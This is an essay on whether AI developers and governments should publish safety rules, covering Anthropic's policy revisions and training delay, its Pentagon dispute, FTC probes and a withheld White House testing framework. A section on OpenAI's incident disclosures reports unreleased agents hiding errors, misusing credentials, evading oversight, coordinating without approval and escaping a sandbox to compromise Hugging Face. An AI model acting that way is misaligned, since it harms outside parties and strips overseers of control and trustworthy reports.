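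In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a broader attack on Anthropic, called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

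*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaders of campaigns to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This range shows that distrust of the company extends well beyond one camp, but the signatories don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead, since Verdon presumably doesn't want it to stop.

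It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic changed its policy quietly. It published the new policy on the day it took effect, with a long explanation and a list of earlier versions. But the announcement never uses the word "pause", so a reader who didn't know the old policy could easily miss what Anthropic had removed.

The public criticism did not stop investors. The organisers released the statement the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The February change may have lost Anthropic some recruits or goodwill, which a share price doesn't capture. Still, a promise constrains a company only if breaking it does the company serious harm, and the largest public offering on record suggests that investors did not penalise Anthropic much for breaking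 this one.

### Rules that change and rules that break

If a publisher can rewrite a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, others can't safely base their own conduct on it. The change list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, shows four more revisions between April and July 2026. Some strengthened the policy, such as the new powers for the trust, and others were clarifications. But after even a harmless revision, a competitor or regulator has to check whether the sentence it relied on is still there. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has the same weakness now that the department must review it every year.

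A rigid rule can become impossible to follow or go out of date. If Anthropic had left its promise to pause in place and then reached a threshold that required security that was impossible to achieve, it would have had to stop indefinitely, break the promise, or interpret the requirement so loosely that it meant very little. Either of the last two would have taught other companies that nobody takes such rules seriously. A rule written in 2023 might also have required the wrong safeguards for models that now write code and work on their own for hours.

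Anthropic tries to take a middle course by making conditional promises. In a stag hunt, a promise to show restraint if others do is what a nervous rival needs to hear. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it admits in its policy that it often won't have enough information. If every company sets the same condition and waits for proof about the others, none ever has to delay. The promise would be more useful if an independent body decided when the condition had been met.

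The history of the policy suggests that a document can support a general norm even if its author can rewrite it. Anthropic revised its framework repeatedly, yet companies kept publishing frameworks and lawmakers began to require them. It is much less clear that such a document can support a norm of stopping. That norm matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to rewrite the document. Anthropic's long explanation does suggest that a norm existed, much as the American explanation about land mines did. But an explanation alone won't preserve the norm if other companies accept it and stop too few models as a result.

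A publisher can partly avoid this dilemma by committing in advance to a procedure for changing the rule. It might remain free to replace a useless test immediately but promise to give outsiders 60 days to object before any weaker safeguard takes effect. The rule could then adapt to new technology, but the publisher would have to defend each weakening of it before benefiting from the change.

### A test of cost: six weeks and fourteen days

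In November 2026, Anthropic made a statement that required it to give up more. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

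The delay is a sunk cost, since the company can't get the six weeks back. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said that no security incident had prompted it. If so, it is a better signal than a delay after an accident, when even a careless company might have to stop. The 14-day wait is an instalment cost because it recurs with each new model, but it is an experiment that Anthropic could easily end.

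The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these steps would delay the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days for the pretraining delay, but thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If the company maintained the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

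Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This result is consistent with Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

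These estimates measure safety benefits, whereas the strength of a costly signal depends on what the sender gives up. A company could lose a lot of money through a delay that barely slows the rest of the field. Here, though, the benefit and the sacrifice are related, because if Anthropic can keep improving its methods during the six weeks, it also loses less than six weeks of progress. It may lose sales by releasing the model later, but Amodei didn't give a figure. The delay is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety, and weak evidence that it would accept the much larger cost of a long pause.

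Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay changed anything. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake delay. Anthropic's policy makes such exposure more likely, since it protects staff who report breaches and bars contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An embedded evaluator who had seen the original training schedule could settle the question.

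Anthropic said in February that it couldn't commit to stopping alone, yet when it decided to delay nine months later, it stopped part of its work alone. The two positions are consistent, because Anthropic remains free under version 3.1 of its policy to pause whenever it sees fit. But competitors can't plan around a choice that Anthropic makes afresh each time. The delay would help create a norm only if other companies expected another one and knew beforehand what would trigger it.

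### A checklist for publishers

A ministry or company can make its published rule harder to dismiss by checking five things before release.

- Observable actions. The rule should describe something that an outsider could see happen or fail to happen. Evaluators can check a 14-day wait against a company's internal records, but they can't check a promise of "appropriate" care.
- Named deciders. Readers should know which officials approve a risky system and who can overrule them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but the board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.
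- Outside checks. Somebody whom the publisher can't easily replace should choose the auditor, and the auditor should be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. A defence ministry that can't admit private auditors could give this role to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.
- Notice before changes. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice at all. A publisher should announce any weaker rule weeks in advance, though it can tighten a rule at once.
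- Public reasons. The publisher should keep the old wording beside the new, state plainly what it has removed, and disclose whether it was close to breaking the old rule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does part of this for the company's safety goals, by preserving each former goal with its original text, target date and outcome.

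## Choosing how much to disclose and counting the cost

A publisher is easier to believe if it says who makes its decisions, gives auditors access and announces changes in advance, but this also gives critics, rivals and courts more to use against it. The risk usually grows as disclosure goes from principles to procedures and decision criteria, and then to records of decisions. A publisher can choose a different level of detail for each part of the same document.

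### What each depth buys and exposes

A published principle, such as a sentence about human responsibility, reveals no secrets and seldom prevents the publisher from doing what it wants. The publisher can hope that others will repeat the wording, as NATO did with "appropriate levels", though they may not change how they act.

A ministry can disclose more in several ways without describing its weapons. In 2023, OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on measures that might reduce mistrust between states over AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists five things a state could disclose about how it makes sure its systems are safe. The table sorts them by depth of disclosure and adds what each would probably achieve and expose.

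| Option | Depth | What it buys | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define which capabilities need extra approval | Procedures | Others can adopt the same category | What the publisher considers dangerous |
| Name who approves them | Procedures | Others can appoint equivalents | Whom to lobby or blame |
| Publish the steps for buying and approving systems | Procedures | Others can set up the same review | Exemptions and waivers |
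| Publish minimum performance standards | Criteria | Others can demand the same reliability | How often an approved system may fail |
| Share test methods | Criteria | Others can run the same tests | What the tests leave out |

Shoker and colleagues credit Directive 3000.09 with some progress on these questions but say it doesn't satisfy all advocates. They also report that some experts imagine allies and adversaries developing basic tests together, since both sides usually want systems that work safely.

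Procedures are probably the most worthwhile thing to publish, because more governments can copy them than can apply detailed criteria. Even so, governments may not copy a good template, and none seems to have copied the directive's two-stage review.

Publishing records of decisions helps the publisher's credibility more than its influence on drafting. Outsiders can use the records to check whether the rules bind anyone, but the records also reveal mistakes, and each published refusal gives an opponent information about a system that didn't work.

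### Adversaries and competitors

An adversary gains most from knowing how a system behaves in the field, such as the imaginary drone ministry's rule that a drone turns back after two minutes without contact. The ministry's testing limit of one mistaken truck in 1,000 runs is much less useful to an enemy, who can't choose which run will fail. A ministry can therefore often publish how reliable a weapon must be and keep its operating settings secret. It should be more careful with test plans, because an enemy who sees that a plan covers jamming but not decoys will know to build decoys.

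An AI company reveals less by publishing a capability threshold, since anyone with access to a released model can find out what it does by trying it. Publishing the test questions would be a mistake, because a developer could then train a model to do well or badly on them.

There is little hard evidence that publishing safety practices harms those who publish them. The main critics of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 object to what it permits and say little about what it reveals to enemies. But the directive contains almost no numbers, so its history is weak evidence about what would happen if the Pentagon published its test limits.

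Competitors seem to gain even less. Shoker and colleagues argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for companies to share the first and withhold the second, and that commercial developers are often willing to release their safety tests. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write the proceedings, so this is good evidence of what companies thought they could share in 2023 without harming their business. But some safety rules contain commercial information. If a company promises to hold a new model back for 60 days, rivals learn how long they have to launch first, and if it lists the customers with early access, they learn whom to approach.

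A company that promotes its own practices may also be accused of trying to burden its competitors. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has said AI companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller firms. The charge is easier to answer if a small firm could afford to follow the published procedure.

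### When conduct departs from the text

Once a company publishes a safety promise, lawyers can compare it with what the company did. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A million dollars is a small sum for a leading AI company, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could do it much more harm by driving away customers and recruits.

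The law requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid this exposure by staying silent, but they can reduce it by promising less. A company can hardly break a promise to do "appropriate" testing, but it clearly breaks a promise to run three named tests every six months if it skips one. The penalty therefore discourages the specific commitments that would make a framework useful to others.

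The FTC can investigate AI companies without an AI law because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

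The evidence that publishing safety promises led to this investigation is weak. The reports don't identify the companies' safety frameworks as the target, and the FTC would have had reason to look into security incidents even if neither company had published a framework. An investigation is also not a finding of wrongdoing. But published frameworks do give investigators something to check. If a framework promises a safeguard and the subpoenaed documents show that the company never built it, the FTC has the start of a deception case.

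On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general filed a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The lawsuit bears more directly on published statements. General assurances of safety are probably riskier for a company than a published procedure, because a company can prove that it followed a procedure but not that a product used by hundreds of millions of people is safe for all of them.

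Ministries face much less legal exposure. The Pentagon, for example, pays no fine if it departs from Directive 3000.09.

### Less freedom to change course

An organisation can change a private rule by telling its staff, but if the rule is public, it also has to explain the change to everyone who relied on it. SB 53 requires large developers that make a material change to their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

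The penalty for loosening a voluntary rule can be milder. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the damage was mainly to its reputation and was apparently bearable.

Shoker and colleagues see flexibility as an advantage of voluntary measures, because governments that won't risk their credibility on a treaty may accept something they can modify or discard. This flexibility is most useful to an organisation with little experience of a technology, because its first criteria will probably be wrong. Such an organisation would do better to publish who makes the decisions and wait a year or two before publishing numerical criteria.

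### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon was soon using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic reportedly asking how the Pentagon was using Claude, which made officials worry that the company might try to restrict uses it disliked. They asked Anthropic and other suppliers to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

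Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon, but it would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the argument over weapons concerned future uses.

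On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two legal designations.

The courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain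 risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

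### Holding a limit and publishing it

The loss from holding a limit is whatever a company would lose by insisting on it in a confidential contract. The loss from publishing the limit is anything more the company loses because other people can read it. Only this second loss counts against publication, since a company that intends to keep the limit would incur the first anyway.

Most of Anthropic's losses seem to have come from holding to its limits rather than from publishing them. Its usage policy prohibits using its models to develop or design weapons, yet the Pentagon adopted Claude widely under the contract. The trouble began when Anthropic asked about particular uses and then refused to accept "all lawful purposes". A secret clause with the same two exceptions would have conflicted just as much with the Pentagon's demand for those terms. The appeals court's reasoning was also based on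 what Anthropic might do to Claude, which doesn't depend on whether its limits were public.

The California ruling suggests the opposite. According to Huamani, the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. That is a penalty for speaking publicly, but publishing a safety rule is different from criticising a government, because a company can put a limit in its usage policy without commenting on any customer. Once the dispute was in the news, though, Amodei could hardly defend the limit without disagreeing with the Pentagon. The publicity may also have made it harder for either side to give way, but there is no comparable private dispute to show by how much.

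Secrecy might even have made things worse. A ministry that built its systems around a product and then discovered the supplier's hidden limits would have more reason to fear manipulation than one that had read those limits before signing.

The dispute has mixed effects on the chance that others will adopt the same limits. Anthropic's refusal is now more credible than anything in its safety framework, because it gave up a large customer to keep its word. But every other company that sells to the Pentagon has seen that refusing can lose it the Pentagon's business. A norm against supplying AI for fully autonomous weapons would need several suppliers to refuse, and the first to do so bears most of the risk.

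Retaliation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary enforcement. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi suggests that the FTC's focus on the company supports this. But the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, and says it has demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

### OpenAI's reports on misbehaving agents

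OpenAI has conducted the most extensive recent experiment with publishing records. On 16 September 2026 it published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, its first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* that all six occurred during training or evaluation, and that the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes how the unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

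By 16 October the total had reached 19. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the latest four cases involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Other developers can use these reports to check their own systems for the same failures, which they could not do with a statement of principles. OpenAI has also given a working answer on which kinds of model behaviour count as an "incident", a question the 2023 workshop left open. If competitors adopt its categories, OpenAI will have shaped a reporting standard.

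Outsiders can't tell how complete the reports are, since OpenAI decides what to publish. Walker notes that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents. Many of those may be trivial or false alarms, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI is hiding serious cases. But readers can't work out how often the agents misbehave from the 19 cases OpenAI chose to publish. The US government's count of disclosed software flaws has the same problem.

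Disclosure has brought OpenAI some legal trouble. In July 2026 it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September a public interest law group sued over the breach, accusing OpenAI of an unfair business practice. Walker reports that the FTC's investigation began before the disclosure, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

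Staying silent also carries risk. Florida's attorney general cited press reports of incidents, some previously unknown to the public, when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. A company deciding whether to disclose an incident should therefore compare the consequences of disclosing it with those of having a journalist, an employee or the victim reveal it later. An incident that harmed someone outside the company probably has little chance of staying secret.

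Incident reports record what went wrong, but they don't show how the company decides whether a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI came closer to showing this in late September, when it announced that it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model at the time, after the model did badly in safety testing. The Pentagon has published no such refusal from its reviews of individual weapons. OpenAI's announcement gives other developers a precedent to cite, and it makes the company's procedure more believable because the company delayed a product it wanted to sell.

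It is too early to say whether the reports are creating a norm. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the problems. The announcement came after OpenAI's first reports, but Curi describes it as a response to what the administration called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, so the mandate would probably have come without the reports.

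### A testing framework the government won't release

The US government has made the opposite choice about its own procedure for frontier models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

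Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get access to them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 further records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

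Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the government's grounds for withholding the records. An index filed with the refusal describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Withheld records | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged communications |
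| A draft executive order cited as covering the framework's legal authority | 7 pages | Privileged communications only |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before release | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and that the government can't separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

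Keeping the framework secret limits its influence on international norms. Foreign governments can't copy it, companies outside the process can't prepare for it, and nobody can cite it to embarrass a government that does less. The administration may not want any of that, since it has generally opposed international rules on AI. But the United States began reviewing frontier models before most other governments, and if it withholds the text, other countries will have to use templates from California, the European Union or the companies.

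### The best case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for a test that somebody could prepare for. If a developer knows which questions government testers will ask, it can train its model to pass while the dangerous ability remains. A foreign intelligence service that knows which abilities alarm the US government also knows which models are most worth stealing. A list of trusted partners is even more sensitive, because it identifies companies that hold an unreleased model and may guard it less well than the developer.

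Confidentiality can also improve the information that officials receive. A company is more likely to admit a weakness or name its customers if its competitors won't read about it. The Political Declaration's endorsers kept their discussions private for a similar reason. Officials who are still learning can also correct a bad rule quickly if no outsiders depend on it yet.

Officials can also influence allies without publishing a procedure by showing it to them in private, much as British and American staff discussed software flaws. This may work almost as well as publication when only a few close allies need to adopt the practice.

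These arguments support withholding test questions, partners' names and some of the thresholds, but they are much less persuasive for the rest of the American framework. The government could disclose who decides, how many days a review may take and how a company can appeal, and this would not help anyone steal or disguise a model. Its secrecy about legal authority is the hardest to justify on safety grounds, since it did not claim that releasing the draft order would harm national security. The Pentagon has published comparable details about its approval of autonomous weapons, which are at least as sensitive.

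### Between publication and secrecy

A publisher can redact a document, show it only to regulators or release it later. Each method protects something different.

Redaction works well when only a few details in a text are dangerous to publish. SB 53 lets developers remove material from their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A ministry that operates drones could likewise publish its rule that they turn back after a fixed time without contact, but redact the number of minutes. Other ministries could copy the rule and choose their own time limit.

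Disclosing to regulators, as companies do when they give the EU their full frameworks, works better than publishing for records and for criteria that an opponent could exploit. It also lets regulators check the publisher's honesty, but it does little to spread the practice abroad unless the regulator then requires the same of other companies. Shoker and colleagues note that other industries also share incident data through trusted third parties, or remove names before sharing it.

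Delaying publication helps when information becomes less sensitive with time. A ministry could publish its reasons for rejecting a drone five years later, once the manufacturer has corrected the fault or abandoned the model. Delay is less useful for criteria, which stay sensitive while they are in force. It can also leave victims uninformed, so a publisher should not delay disclosing an incident that affected someone outside the organisation. A fixed release date is also important, because a promise to publish "when appropriate" is hard to tell apart from a refusal.

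### A worked decision

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI company wants other developers to adopt a rule for approving new models, and that having the rule spread in the company's own terms would be worth 100. The company estimates a 20 per cent chance of this if it publishes only principles, 35 per cent if it also publishes the procedure, and 40 per cent if it adds the criteria. It intends to follow the rule in any case, so it counts only the costs of publishing.

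| | Procedure | Procedure and criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Help to adversaries | 1 | 6 |
| Help to competitors | 1 | 3 |
| Legal exposure | 3 | 8 |
| Lost freedom to change course | 4 | 7 |
| Political retaliation | 2 | 2 |
| **Total cost** | **11** | **26** |
| Gain from the higher chance of success | 15 | 20 |
| **Net result** | **+4** | **−6** |

Publishing the procedure raises the chance by 15 percentage points, which is worth 15, and costs 11. Publishing the criteria as well would add only 5 to the gain but 15 to the cost, so the company should publish only the procedure.

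With a result of only 4, a small error in the estimates could change the decision, so the company should check how wrong each estimate would have to be to do so. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Publishing the procedure loses value if | Adding criteria beats publishing only principles if | Adding criteria beats publishing the procedure alone if |
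|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after publication | It is below 31% | It is above 46% | It is above 50% |
| Total cost | It is above 15 | It is below 20 | It is below 16 |
| Value of the rule | It is below about 73 | It is above 130 | It is above 300 |

The chance of success without publication matters as much as the chance with it. If other developers were already moving towards the same rule and the chance without publication was 25 per cent, publishing the procedure would produce a net loss of 1. The chance without publication is the hardest figure to estimate because the company must judge what others would have done without its example, and most publishers will probably set it too low.

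The case for publishing criteria would be stronger in a field where other developers have the staff to apply them and are waiting for someone to propose a number. If publishing the criteria raised the chance to 55 per cent, the net result would be +9, better than the procedure alone. The case would be weaker for a rule that most developers couldn't carry out.

If the company redacts the sensitive numbers, the scores for helping adversaries and competitors fall back to 1 each, and the total cost falls from 26 to 19. Assuming the redacted text persuades just as many developers, the net result rises to +1, which is still worse than publishing the procedure alone. Most of the remaining cost comes from legal exposure and lost freedom, because a court can hold the company to its criteria even if the public can't read them in full. The company might gain more from a clear procedure for revising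 the criteria than from redacting them.

A defence ministry would fill in the table differently. It has little legal exposure, but an enemy who learns its criteria may use them to kill its soldiers, so helping adversaries could outweigh all the other drawbacks combined. It also needs to judge each criterion separately, because the permitted error rate in tests may be safe to publish while the time limit on a lost radio link is not.

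Either publisher can publish its procedure now and add criteria later if others ask for them, but it can't take back a number that an adversary has already read. Waiting also has a drawback, though, if another organisation publishes its criteria first.
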